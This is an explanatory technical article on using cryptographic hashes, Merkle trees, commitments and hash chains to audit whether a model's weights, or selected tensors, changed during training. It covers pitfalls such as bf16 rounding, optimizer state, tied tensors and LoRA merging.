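# Hashing Model Weights to Audit Changes During Training

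## What is a hash of a model's weights?

A hash of a model's weights is a short, fixed-length string computed from the bits that store the model's parameters. The same bits always give the same string, and changing even one bit gives, for practical purposes, a different one. A developer or an outside auditor can therefore hash the weights before and after a stretch of training and compare the two strings to learn whether the stored parameters have changed. This helps check promises that all or part of a model will stay fixed, such as a promise that fine-tuning will alter only the last few layers, or that a model in service is still the one an examiner approved. If the strings differ, they do not show how far the parameters have moved or whether the model now behaves differently.

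### Tensors, checkpoints and updates

The parameters, or weights, of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, which software groups into tensors, named arrays of numbers such as the weight matrix of one layer. In PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, a dictionary called the state_dict maps each layer's name to its tensor. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes a model by working through that dictionary.

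A checkpoint is the saved state of a model at one point in training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 language models so that others could study how such models develop. Besides the weights, a checkpoint may include the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that determines how each weight changes. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, includes both in its checkpoints.

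Training proceeds in steps. At each step the software takes a batch of data, measures the model's error on it with a loss function, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, writes the update as

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(W_t, B_t) + \xi_t$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. The gradient $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the weights move against it, and $\xi_t$ is random noise. Weight drift is the difference between the current weights and those of a reference checkpoint, which accumulates over many such steps. Researchers often reduce it to a single number, such as the L2 distance or the cosine similarity. The L2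 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two sets of weights as vectors, and equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

### From numbers to bytes

A hash function takes bytes as its input, so the format of the numbers matters. Models commonly store each weight in 32 bits (fp32) or in one of two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16. Both 16-bit formats use one bit for the sign, but fp16 uses 5 bits for the exponent, which sets the range of possible values, and 10 for the fraction, which sets the precision, while bf16 uses 8 and 7. The format can also affect training. According to a copy of the Pythia documentation at Ecosyste.ms, the developers used fp16 for every model except the 1-billion-parameter one, which they trained in bf16 because its loss had jumped late in training under fp16 and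 could not recover.

The same value has different bytes in different formats. In hexadecimal, the number 1 is 3C00 in fp16, 3F80 in bf16 and 3F800000 in fp32. Converting a bf16 tensor to fp32 therefore doubles its length and changes its hash without changing any values. An update can also be too small to change the hash. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 1/128 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 rounds back to 1 and the stored bits stay the same. For this reason, many training programs keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights beside the 16-bit one. A small update can then change the master copy without changing the 16-bit copy or its hash, so an auditor has to know which copy was hashed.

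Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In fp16, adding 1 to 2048 gives 2048, because the format can't represent 2049, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s together first gives 2050. A training step sums a huge number of terms, and different hardware sums them in a different order, so two runs of the same step can end with slightly different bits even if both are done honestly.

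### Cryptographic hash functions

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a digest, a string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is a sentence or a 20-gigabyte checkpoint. The *Secure Hash Standard* (2015), from the US standards institute NIST, specifies SHA-256 and describes digests as a way to detect whether a message has changed since the digest was generated.

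Some pairs of different inputs, called collisions, must have the same digest. Bellare and Rogaway argue this using the pigeonhole principle. There are $2^{256}$ messages of 256 bits, but the older function SHA-1 has only $2^{160}$ possible outputs, so a great many messages must share an output. A good hash function still has collisions, but nobody can find one.

NIST's *Hash Functions* distinguishes two versions of that claim. Collision resistance means that it is computationally infeasible to find any two different inputs with the same digest. Second-preimage resistance means that it is computationally infeasible to find a different input with the same digest as a given input. Finding a collision is easier because the attacker can choose both inputs. It takes about $2^{n/2}$ attempts for an $n$-bit digest, while matching a given input takes closer to $2^n$. NIST puts the strength of SHA-256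 at 128 bits for collisions and, for second preimages, at 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the input. For a model with 2.8 billion 16-bit parameters, that logarithm is about 26, which leaves about 230 bits.

The relevant figure depends on who might cheat. A thief who wants to swap a file after an honest developer has published its digest needs a second preimage. A dishonest trainer needs only a collision, because the trainer produces both the "before" and "after" weights and could in principle prepare a colliding pair in advance. An audit of training therefore relies on collision resistance and the 128-bit figure, and $2^{128}$ attempts are still far more than anyone can make.

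That figure assumes that no shortcut exists. Cryptanalysts look for one by attacking versions of SHA-256 that use fewer than the full 64 steps per block of input. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* reports a colliding pair found in 1.2 hours on 64 threads. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought practical attacks to 35 steps. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), estimates the complexity of a 38-step collision at $2^{104.3}$; its 39-step attack works only on the sister function SHA-512. The full SHA-256 still has a wide safety margin, unlike SHA-1, which NIST rates below 80 bits against collisions and has disallowed for digital signatures since the end of 2013.

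For any fixed hash function, a short program exists that prints a colliding pair, even if nobody knows how to write it. The claim that no efficient program can find a collision is therefore strictly false. Rogaway and Shrimpton, in *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, avoid this problem by defining collision resistance for a family of functions, from which a random key picks one. SHA-256 as used in practice has no such key. People trust it because many skilled attempts to find a collision have failed, although nobody has proved that it is collision resistant.

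### What follows from comparing two digests

Suppose that an auditor applies the same hash function, in the same way, to a tensor before and after an update. If the digests differ, the bytes differ. This is certain, because a function cannot give two outputs for one input. If the digests are equal, the bytes are equal unless somebody has found a collision. (Chance alone would produce one between two unrelated inputs with a probability of about $2^{-256}$.)

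Comparing hashes tests whether two tensors' bytes are equal. To conclude that the tensors themselves are equal, the auditor also needs their format and shape, since the same 32 bytes can hold a 4×4 matrix of 16-bit numbers or a 2×8 one. A well-designed hash covers a tensor's name, shape and format as well as its contents.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a study of how the Pythia models develop during training, required every checkpoint of a model to have a different digest, since training should change the weights. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed this test because files labelled with different training steps held identical weights. Xun notes that checking the file sizes, or whether the files loaded, would not have revealed the fault. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining* (W. Li, 2026) examined five published generations of the model and found corrupted files in the last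 three.

One of those generations also shows that digests can't distinguish a near-copy from an unrelated model. All the checkpoints of its standard version were copies of a single set of weights. Those weights were nearly, but not exactly, the same as the final checkpoint of a sister model trained on deduplicated data, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. (The standard and deduplicated models of an earlier generation have a similarity of about 0.45.) The near-match was a valuable clue to what had gone wrong, but comparing digests could not have revealed it.

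Hash functions are designed so that flipping one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the digest, in a pattern that nobody can predict. Two almost equal tensors therefore have digests as different as those of two unrelated tensors. If similar inputs had similar digests, an attacker could approach a target digest through small adjustments to the input. But this also means that a digest carries no information about the size of a change. Flipping one bit in one weight and retraining the whole model both produce a mismatch. Li's attempts to reproduce Pythia's training came as close as a cosine similarity of 0.999994 to the published weights, and every one of them would have failed a hash comparison.

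To measure the size of a change, an auditor needs the weights themselves or a summary other than a hash. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a scheme for recording training runs, uses a "quasi-geometric" fingerprint for the parameters, so that a verifier can compare a checkpoint with the record by distance. It uses an ordinary hash for the optimizer state, where the verifier only needs to check for an exact match.

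### Merkle trees

A single digest of a whole model shows that something changed, but not where. A Merkle tree keeps the single digest and makes it possible to locate the change. For a model with four tensors, $T_1$ to $T_4$, we hash each tensor, then hash the digests in pairs until one is left, the root. The table shows what happens when training alters only $T_3$, where $H$ is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end.

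| Digest | Input to the hash function | After a change to $T_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $T_1$ | same |
| $h_2$ | $T_2$ | same |
| $h_3$ | $T_3$ | different |
| $h_4$ | $T_4$ | same |
| $h_{12}$ | $h_1$ ‖ $h_2$ | same |
| $h_{34}$ | $h_3$ ‖ $h_4$ | different |
| root | $h_{12}$ ‖ $h_{34}$ | different |

An auditor who kept the old digests starts at the root and follows the mismatches down through $h_{34}$ to $h_3$. The software also has to recompute only the digests on that path. Someone who knows only the root can check that a given $T_3$ belongs under it by getting $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, recomputing the root, and comparing the two. A false $T_3$ would pass only if there were a collision somewhere along the way. The number of extra digests grows with the logarithm of the number of blocks, so each check in a tree over a million blocks needs about 20.

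The blocks at the bottom can be fixed-size pieces of the weights instead of whole tensors. Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes and hash them in parallel on a graphics processor. Ordinary hashing processes a file from start to end, which they report takes up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model of about 1.6 billion parameters. Their parallel version was 11 to 269 times faster than the baseline, depending on the model and the hash function. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a flatter design for its auditing system, AFTUNE, which hashes all the chunks of a tensor in parallel and then hashes the list of results. This is simpler, but proving that one chunk belongs to the tensor requires the whole list. Identical weights produce different digests under different designs or block sizes, so two parties must agree on the procedure before a mismatch can show that their weights differ.

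### Digests, commitments and signatures

An outsider can learn very little from a digest alone. If a developer announces after training that the digests from before and after were equal, the outsider has only the developer's word that either digest came from the real weights.

Publishing the digest before the weights turns it into a commitment, a published value that fixes data without revealing it. When the developer later discloses the weights, anyone can hash them and check that the result matches the published digest. Collision resistance prevents the developer from swapping in different weights with the same digest. An outsider who suspects that the hidden weights are those of a public model could still confirm the guess by hashing that model and comparing digests. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random string to the input before hashing.

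*SciCheck* requires the scientist to hash each epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and record the root on a public ledger before the verifier chooses which segments of the run to recompute. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The verifier chooses using randomness that did not exist when the root was recorded, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training by a hired provider, also has the provider post a Merkle root over its saved states. In both cases, the commitment prevents whoever trains the model from altering a state after learning that it will be examined. A provider can still commit to invented numbers, and detecting this requires a further check on the computation.

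A digital signature shows who vouched for a model's weights. The developer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key approved that digest. Gan and Ghodsi sign model digests this way using Sigstore, an existing system for signing software. A signature doesn't prove that the signer told the truth about how the weights were produced, and without a trusted timestamp it doesn't prove when they signed. Signatures also depend on collision resistance. If a harmless model and a harmful one had the same digest, a signature for the first would also be valid for the second, which is why the weakness of SHA-1 matters so much for signing.

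### Two meanings of "parameter subspace"

A developer who promises not to change a "subspace" of the parameters may mean a selection of named parameters, such as the embedding matrix, the first 20 layers, or certain rows of one matrix. "Protected set" is a clearer name for this. Hashing suits a protected set well because its numbers are stored in specific bytes. The per-layer digests in *Sentry* are an example, which Gan and Ghodsi offer for fine-tuning that changes some layers and freezes the rest.

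In linear algebra, a subspace is a set of directions. A model's weights together form one point in a space with one dimension per weight, and a direction in that space can involve every weight at once. For example, a model might have two weights, 0.5 and 0.2. Protecting the first weight means keeping it at 0.5, while protecting the diagonal direction (1, 1) means keeping the sum of the weights at 0.7. An update that adds 0.3 to the first weight and subtracts 0.3 from the second preserves the sum but changes the bytes of both weights, and so the hash of each. A protected set of weights is the special case in which the directions run along the axes, one for each protected weight.

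Nagaraj points out that a small change to the weights in a direction to which the model's output is sensitive may alter its behaviour much more than a large change in an insensitive direction. A promise about the sensitive directions could therefore be worth more than one about a list of layers. But the quantity it protects, like the sum in the example, is not in the file, so somebody has to compute it from the weights, with rounding, before hashing it.

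## How do you check that selected tensors did not change in training?

To check that a protected set of tensors did not change, an auditor computes a digest of the tensors before training, computes it again the same way afterwards, and compares the two. Mistakes usually come from hashing the wrong values or from serializing the same values differently the second time.

### The procedure

1. List the protected tensors by name, with an exact index range for any slice. Fix the list before training, so that nobody can later drop a tensor that moved.
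2. Put the list in a fixed order, such as the alphabetical order of the names.
3. For each tensor, write out its name, slice, number format and shape, followed by its raw bytes.
4. Hash each of these strings separately.
5. Join the digests in order and hash the result, which gives one digest for the whole set. Keep the separate digests to locate any change.
6. Train the model.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the same list and compare.

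In pseudocode, where ‖ again means joining two strings:

```
function digest_set(model, protected):
    digests = []
    for (name, slice) in sort(protected):
        t = model.get(name)[slice]      # stop with an error if missing
        header = encode(name, slice, t.format, t.shape)
        data = bytes(t, row_major, little_endian)
        digests.append(SHA256(length(header) ‖ header ‖ data))
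    return SHA256(join(digests)), digests

before = digest_set(model, protected)
train(model)
after = digest_set(model, protected)
unchanged = (before == after)
```

The header has to be unambiguous. If a script joined the name and the first dimension directly, the headers for a tensor called "w1" with 12 rows and one called "w11" with 2 rows would both begin with "w112". Writing each field's length before the field prevents this.

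The bytes need rules too, so that each tensor has only one possible encoding. The safetensors file format, described in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, already has suitable rules. Each tensor has a name, a number format and a shape. The file stores the tensor's numbers row by row, without gaps, and puts the least significant byte of each number first. The row-by-row rule matters because a program can transpose a matrix by changing only the order in which it reads the numbers from memory. Copying the memory directly would then give the bytes of the original matrix.

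Hashing the whole safetensors file is a less precise test because the digest also covers the header. The header can contain free-form notes and trailing spaces, so saving the same tensors with a new note changes the digest.

Step 5 depends on the order of the digests, so swapping two layers changes the result. Some faster methods add the digests together, and a sum is the same in any order. Gan and Ghodsi use one such method, so they include each block's index in its digest to detect swapped blocks.

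### False alarms

A hash mismatch proves that the bytes differ, but the cause may be how a program stored the tensor, most commonly a change in number format. Converting bf16 weights to fp32 loses nothing, so the auditor can convert them back and hash them again. Converting fp32 weights to bf16 discards digits that no later conversion can recover.

Large models are usually split into pieces, or shards, across several processors. If a run starts on four processors and resumes on eight, every shard has a new digest even though the full tensors are the same. The auditor should therefore hash the full tensors, after removing any padding the program added to make them divide evenly. Tensor names can also change. PyTorch's wrapper for training on several processors puts "module." in front of every name, which changes every header in the pseudocode unless the script removes the prefix.

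Floating-point formats have two zeros, 0 and −0, which compare as equal but have different bytes (0000 and 8000 in bf16). Negative zeros can arise when a program prunes a model by multiplying unwanted weights by 0, since −0.3 times 0 is −0. Under standard floating-point rules, −0 plus 0 is 0, so even adding an update of zero can change a tensor's digest. An auditor who doesn't care about the sign of zero can replace −0 with 0 before computing both hashes.

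Quantized models, which store weights in very few bits, cause a subtler false alarm. A typical 4-bit format stores a code for each weight and a scale that a block of weights shares. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives an example with two weights, 1.00 and 0.80, where the scale is the larger weight and anything above 0.8615 times the scale gets the top code, 15. The second weight gets code 14. Suppose training lowers the first weight to 0.87 and leaves the second unchanged. Under the old scale, both codes stay the same. Running the quantizer again sets the scale to 0.87, and the second weight, now 0.92 times the scale, gets code 15 even though its value did not change. The auditor should therefore hash the stored codes and scales rather than requantize the weights for the comparison.

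### Missed changes

A match can also mislead if the hash didn't cover all the numbers that were promised to stay fixed. Batch normalization layers, for example, keep a running mean and variance of their inputs, which the model later uses to make predictions. Ordinary training updates these statistics as data passes through the layer, without using gradients. PyTorch leaves them out of its list of parameters, though it normally includes them in the state_dict. JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, also treats them separately. JAX's *Stateful computations* lists batch-normalization statistics as a kind of state alongside the parameters. Someone can therefore freeze every parameter, find that the parameter hashes match, and still have a model that gives different outputs.

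Freezing a tensor can cause a hashing script to miss it. In NetKet, a JAX-based library for quantum physics, the function that freezes parameters moves them to another collection, so a script that hashes only the ordinary parameters would skip the frozen ones.

Tied tensors cause a similar problem. Many language models use a single array both as the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and as the output head, which turns vectors into scores for the next token. PyTorch's usual list of named parameters includes this array only once, under the first of its names. A script that searches the list for the output head finds nothing and hashes an empty selection, whose digest is the same before and after any training. The pseudocode therefore stops when a name is missing.

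Slices are easy to get wrong because frameworks arrange matrices differently. *Flax debugging* (Thomas, 2026) describes a small JAX model whose embedding has 50,257 rows, one per token, and 768 columns. The output head has 768 rows and 50,257 columns. To protect one token's weights, an auditor needs a row of the embedding and a column of the output head. Selecting row 10 in both would protect token 10 in the embedding, but one of the 768 dimensions for every token in the output head.

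A script can also hash an outdated copy of the weights. According to Google's *Train a model on GPU with JAX, Optax, and Fashion-MNIST*, a JAX training step returns new arrays and leaves the old ones unchanged. Hashing the old arrays after training will therefore always give a match, even if the new ones differ.

A simple test catches most of these errors. Before training, the auditor changes one number inside each protected tensor or slice, checks that the digest changes, and restores the number. Changing a number just outside a slice should not change the digest.

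### How a frozen tensor can move

Sometimes the mismatch is real and the developer is surprised by it. Setting a tensor's gradient to zero doesn't necessarily freeze it, because the optimizer may use more than the current gradient. In PyTorch, stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, both of which are off unless the user sets them, works as follows:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + g_t + \lambda w_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta v_{t+1}$$

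Here $w$ is a weight, $g$ is its gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Momentum, $\mu$, carries over part of the previous updates through $v$. Weight decay, $\lambda$, pulls each weight towards zero. Momentum and weight decay can still change a weight when its gradient is zero.

Both effects appear in questions on PyTorch's forum. In *How to freeze or fix the specific(subset, partial) weight in convolution filter*, a user set the gradient of part of a filter to zero before each update, but the weights kept changing. Setting momentum to zero didn't help, but setting weight decay to zero did. The user's learning rate was 0.1 and the weight decay was 0.0005, so without momentum each step shrinks a weight by one part in 20,000, or about 5% over 1,000 steps.

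A forum user called gathierry had the other problem in *Detached weights still being updated*. The layer trained normally for five steps before the freeze, so the momentum buffer $v$ still held the effect of earlier gradients. The weights kept moving when weight decay was set to zero, but seemed to stop when momentum was set to zero. With $\mu$ = 0.9, as here, the total movement after the gradient stops is nine times the last step.

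The word "seemed" is needed because gathierry was watching the layer's printed mean, which PyTorch shows to four decimal places by default. The original settings included weight decay, which shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per step. That is far too little to notice in the printed mean, but one step is enough to change the digest of an fp32 tensor.

AdamW, which is often used to train language models, subtracts the weight decay in a separate operation. With PyTorch's default learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01 for *AdamW*, the decay also shrinks each weight by one part in 100,000 per step. An auditor who has the weights can easily recognise a change caused only by decay, because every weight in the tensor shrinks by the same proportion.

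The usual remedy in PyTorch is to leave the tensor's gradient as "None". According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the optimizer skips a tensor whose gradient is "None" but still takes a step if the gradient is zero. This works only for whole tensors, since a gradient can't be "None" for some entries and numbers for the rest. To freeze a slice, the advice on the forum is to copy the old values back after each step, so the auditor has to hash after the copying.

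In Optax, an optimizer library for JAX, the `masked` function applies an optimizer to selected tensors, and the other updates are "passed through", according to Optax's description. A developer who wraps Adam in `masked`, expecting the other tensors to stay fixed, will instead add their raw gradients to them. This moves those tensors in the direction that raises the loss, without a learning rate to limit the step. The function `set_to_zero` keeps tensors fixed, because applying its updates leaves the parameters unchanged, according to Optax's description.

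Frozen tensors can also change if the optimizer's transformations are chained in the wrong order. Optax's `freeze` sets the chosen tensors' updates to zero, but if AdamW comes after it in the chain, AdamW's weight decay still changes those tensors. Optax's `selective_transform` avoids this by sending the frozen tensors to `set_to_zero` and only the others to the optimizer.

### Which copy to hash

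Adding 0.001 to a bf16 weight of 1 leaves its stored bits unchanged. The next bf16 number is 1.0078125, and 1.001 is below the halfway point, 1.00390625, so it rounds back to 1. The table shows a weight that starts at 1 and receives an update of 0.001 at each step, with its bytes in hexadecimal.

| Step | fp32 master copy | bf16 copy rounded from the master | bf16 weight with no master |
|---|---|---|---|
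| 0 | 1.000 (3F800000) | 1 (3F80) | 1 (3F80) |
| 1 | 1.001 (3F8020C5) | 1 (3F80) | 1 (3F80) |
| 2 | 1.002 (3F80418A) | 1 (3F80) | 1 (3F80) |
| 3 | 1.003 (3F80624F) | 1 (3F80) | 1 (3F80) |
| 4 | 1.004 (3F808314) | 1.0078125 (3F81) | 1 (3F80) |

The digest of the master copy changes at the first step, but the digest of the bf16 copy changes only at the fourth, when the accumulated updates pass the halfway point to the next bf16 value. Without a master copy, each update would be rounded away separately, and the weight would still be 1 after a million steps.

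Rounding hides a large share of real updates. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with fp32 master copies. At each step, about 99% of the parameters received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the bf16 values did not change.

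The remaining 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model is still 70 million numbers, so a digest of the whole model would change. A digest is more likely to miss training in small tensors with large values, such as the vectors of scaling factors in normalization layers, whose values are often near 1. A typical Adam update is no larger than the learning rate, which is 0.000003 in these experiments. A factor of exactly 1 would need about 650 steps of that size downwards, or 1,300 upwards, before its bf16 value changed.

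The part of an update that is lost in rounding to bf16 can affect a model's performance. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that a single step raised an fp32 model's score on 64 logic puzzles from 0.17 to 0.84, while the score of the version rounded to bf16 did not change. This is one small experiment, but it is a good reason to treat the fp32 master copy as important.

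Some programs keep no master copy of the weights. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning robot-control models and found that 9 had a default or documented recipe without one. Singh also copied the weights before every 100th step of several runs and counted how many were the same afterwards. In the runs without a master copy, rounding had erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights. In *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026), a 40-step test on a language model at a learning rate of 0.000005 left 93% of the weights bit-identical. Finding many identical weights after training is therefore poor evidence that anyone froze them.

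Rounding can also hide the weight decay described above. A bf16 weight has to move by at least one part in 512 to change, so a change of one part in 100,000 is rounded away. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a bf16 model with AdamW's default settings and leaves a zero gradient on a supposedly frozen tensor. Without a higher-precision master copy of the weights, the tensor passes the hash check however long training lasts. With a master copy, the master's hash changes at the first step, but the bf16 copy starts to change only after about 200 steps.

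The auditor should hash the fp32 master copy if one exists. If the master is unchanged, any bf16 copy made from it by ordinary rounding is unchanged too, but the master can change without changing the bf16 copy. If the promise covers the model that users receive, the auditor should also hash the released copy, since someone could alter it after the conversion. Many training programs store the master with the optimizer's state, so a script that reads only the model's state dictionary will miss it.

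The script should also read the number format from the tensors, not the settings. Singh found that the software for one model, SmolVLA, accepted an instruction to use fp32 but ignored it. By default, 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights were in bf16, although Singh's reading of the code had suggested the default was safe.

### Adapters, before and after merging

An adapter is a small set of added parameters that a developer trains while the base model stays frozen. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

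$$W' = W + sBA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, then $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, against almost 17 million in $W$.

While the adapter is separate from the base model, the procedure works unchanged. The protected set is the whole base model, and its digest should be the same before and after training, even if the adapter has changed the model's behaviour. The adapter needs its own digest. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a scheme for proving how a model was trained, builds its model digest from a hash of each tensor and makes separate commitments to the adapter's tensors.

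Developers often merge the adapter into the base before release, replacing $W$ with $W'$. This changes the bytes of the base matrices, so the check correctly fails, but the digest doesn't show that the change was a LoRA update. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) compares a 32-byte hash with sending the full difference between two models, which takes 216 megabytes in its example, and notes that the hash "cannot distinguish a rank-8 LoRA update from an arbitrary modification".

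An auditor who has the original base and the adapter can check both against their digests, repeat the merge, and compare the result with the released weights. The repeated merge must use the same number format and order of operations as the developer's, because a difference in rounding is enough to cause a mismatch.

Subtracting the adapter from the merged weights is less reliable. For example, if an adapter adds 0.006 to a bf16 weight of 0.99609375, the last value below 1, the sum is 1.00209375, which rounds to 1. Subtracting 0.006 then gives 0.994, which rounds to 0.9921875, one bf16 value below the original. The recovered base would fail the check even if the developer was honest, so the developer should keep the original file.

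### Tensors that ought to change

Hashing the trainable tensors as well gives the auditor a control. If their digests also match, the training may have done nothing, and the match on the protected set means little.

Thomas used hashes in this way in June 2026 to debug a model with 77 million parameters. The model had only an embedding and an output head, and its task was to repeat its input. The loss stayed at 10.82, the score for guessing at random among 50,257 tokens. The gradients looked reasonable, so Thomas suspected that the program wasn't applying them. Printing the parameters was no help, because there were too many and any changes would be tiny.

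Thomas converted the two fp32 arrays to bytes and printed a hash of each at every step. Neither hash changed, because one line of code used the wrong compiler command. Thomas was using JAX with Flax, a neural-network library that updates parameters in place and needs its own command, `nnx.jit`, to carry those updates out of the compiled function. The line used JAX's general command, `jax.jit`, so the updates were lost. After Thomas corrected the line, both hashes changed at every step and the loss began to fall, from 10.824 to 10.785 and then 10.741.

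Thomas used Python's built-in `hash` function, which is quick to type and good enough for finding a bug. But it isn't cryptographic, and it normally hashes bytes with a new random seed each time Python starts, so the same weights would give a different value in another run. An auditor comparing checkpoints from different days needs a fixed function such as SHA-256.

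## How do hashes taken during training become an audit trail?

Digests taken before and after training don't record the model's states in between. A developer can hash the model more often and keep a list of the results, but whoever keeps the list can change an entry later. A hash chain makes such a change detectable, because each record contains the digest of the previous record.

### A chain over three updates

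Nagaraj proposes the following chain for models that go on learning after release:

$$h_0 = H(W_0), \qquad h_t = H\big(W_t \,\|\, h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(B_t)\big)$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights after update $t$, and $B_t$ for the batch of data recorded with that update. Three updates give

$$\begin{aligned} h_1 &= H\big(W_1 \,\|\, h_0 \,\|\, H(B_1)\big) \\ h_2 &= H\big(W_2 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, H(B_2)\big) \\ h_3 &= H\big(W_3 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, H(B_3)\big) \end{aligned}$$

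Since $h_3$ depends on $h_2$, which depends on $h_1$, a change to any earlier weight or batch carries through to the end.

The same property prevents an auditor from using $h_t$ to check that weights, such as those in a protected tensor, stayed fixed. If the learning rate is zero and the developer feeds in the same batch three times, the weights never change. But the input to the hash function contains $h_0$ at the first step, $h_1$ at the second and $h_2$ at the third, so all three outputs differ.

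Checking this chain also requires a lot of data, because the weights themselves go into each hash. To recompute the hashes for 1,000 steps of a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, an auditor would need 1,000 copies of the weights, or 14 terabytes. If each record contains a digest of the weights instead, the auditor can check the links from the records alone and fetch the weights only for steps that seem worth examining.

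### What to put in each record

The record therefore needs a separate, unchained digest of the protected set. A workable format has these fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Number | Position in the chain, and the training step |
| Protected set | Digest of the protected tensors, computed the same way every time |
| Whole state | Digest of all the weights and the optimizer's state |
| Data | Digest of the batches used since the last record, in order |
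| Settings | Digest of the training code and its settings |
| Time | When the developer made the record |
| Previous | Digest of the previous record |

The developer encodes each field with its length, joins the encoded fields and hashes the result. The next record includes this digest. Record 0 describes the starting model. It should also contain the list of protected tensors and the rules for encoding them, so that nobody can shorten the list partway through training.

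Suppose that three updates train the rest of the model and leave the protected set alone. With letters standing for digests, the main fields are:

| Record | Protected set | Whole state | Data | Previous | Digest of this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $p$ | $s_0$ | none | none | $r_0$ |
| 1 | $p$ | $s_1$ | $b_1$ | $r_0$ | $r_1$ |
| 2 | $p$ | $s_2$ | $b_2$ | $r_1$ | $r_2$ |
| 3 | $p$ | $s_3$ | $b_3$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ |

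The auditor checks that the protected-set column contains the same value in every record. If update 2 had changed a protected tensor, record 2 would contain a different value in that column. The last two columns change in every record, whether or not the weights do, and serve only to link the records.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a similar ledger for showing how purchased data contributed to a model. Each entry contains the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, some evaluation scores and a SHA-256 commitment to the parameters. A hash chain links the entries. Some details would need changing before an auditor could use the ledger to check a protected set. The commitment includes a random number to hide the weights, so if the developer draws a new number each time, equal weights have different commitments. If the developer kept one secret number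 for the whole run, the auditor could see when weights were equal, and outsiders still couldn't confirm a guess about them.

The software also rounds each weight to eight decimal places before hashing. Neighbouring fp32 numbers near 0.01 are only about a billionth apart, so roughly ten of them round to the same value, and a small update could leave the hash unchanged. The ledger's commitment to the dataset has a similar gap because it covers document IDs. Unless the IDs depend on the text, someone could edit a document without changing the commitment.

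### Who holds the final digest?

Nagaraj tested the chain on a toy classifier with 24 parameters. After ten simulated training steps, Nagaraj simulated cheating by going back to step 3, adding 0.01 to the weights and recomputing the chain from there. All eight digests from step 3 to step 10 changed, and the old and new versions of $h_{10}$ differed in about half their bits. The construction guarantees this result for any secure hash function, so the test mainly confirms that the code worked.

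Every link in the altered chain was also valid, because the cheat had recomputed them all. An auditor who received only that version would have found nothing wrong. Detecting the change required the original $h_{10}$. A hash chain therefore exposes a rewritten history only to someone who already holds the original final digest, and that person must be outside the developer's control.

A developer can commit to its training records by publishing the latest digest somewhere it can't later edit, or by sending it to the auditor. This exposes only changes made after the digest is shared. If a developer publishes one digest at the end of a three-month run, it has had three months to revise the history. Publishing the latest digest every day cuts that to a day, since each digest covers all the records before it.

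The developer can write any time in the time field, so the field offers no protection by itself. An outside timestamping service can sign the digest together with the current time, which proves that the record existed by then. To prove that the record is not older than claimed, the developer can include in it a public value that nobody could have predicted, such as the hash of a public ledger's newest block.

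A developer could also keep two chains and send a different final digest to each of two auditors. Both chains would pass verification, and the auditors would discover the deception only if they compared digests. Publishing the final digest in one place that everyone consults prevents this.

Several systems already send digests to other parties during training. In the fine-tuning service that *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes, the provider sends digests to the client. The client never sees the matching data, but can later have chosen parts of the run recomputed and checked against the digests inside secure hardware on the provider's side. The public ledger in *SciCheck* would serve the same purpose, although the paper's experiments did not implement it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained across widely distributed computers, describes training machines that broadcast the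 SHA-256 digest of each checkpoint to relay servers. Machines that generate text with the model discard any download that doesn't match its digest. This is meant to catch faulty downloads, but it also leaves copies of the digests on other machines during the run.

Another option is for the training platform, rather than the developer, to keep the records. With *AIBoMGen* (2026), a developer submits the model, data and settings to a platform, which returns the trained model with a signed list of its components and their hashes. A separate verifier can check this list. The developer can't change the list without invalidating the signature, but the verifier has to trust whoever runs the platform.

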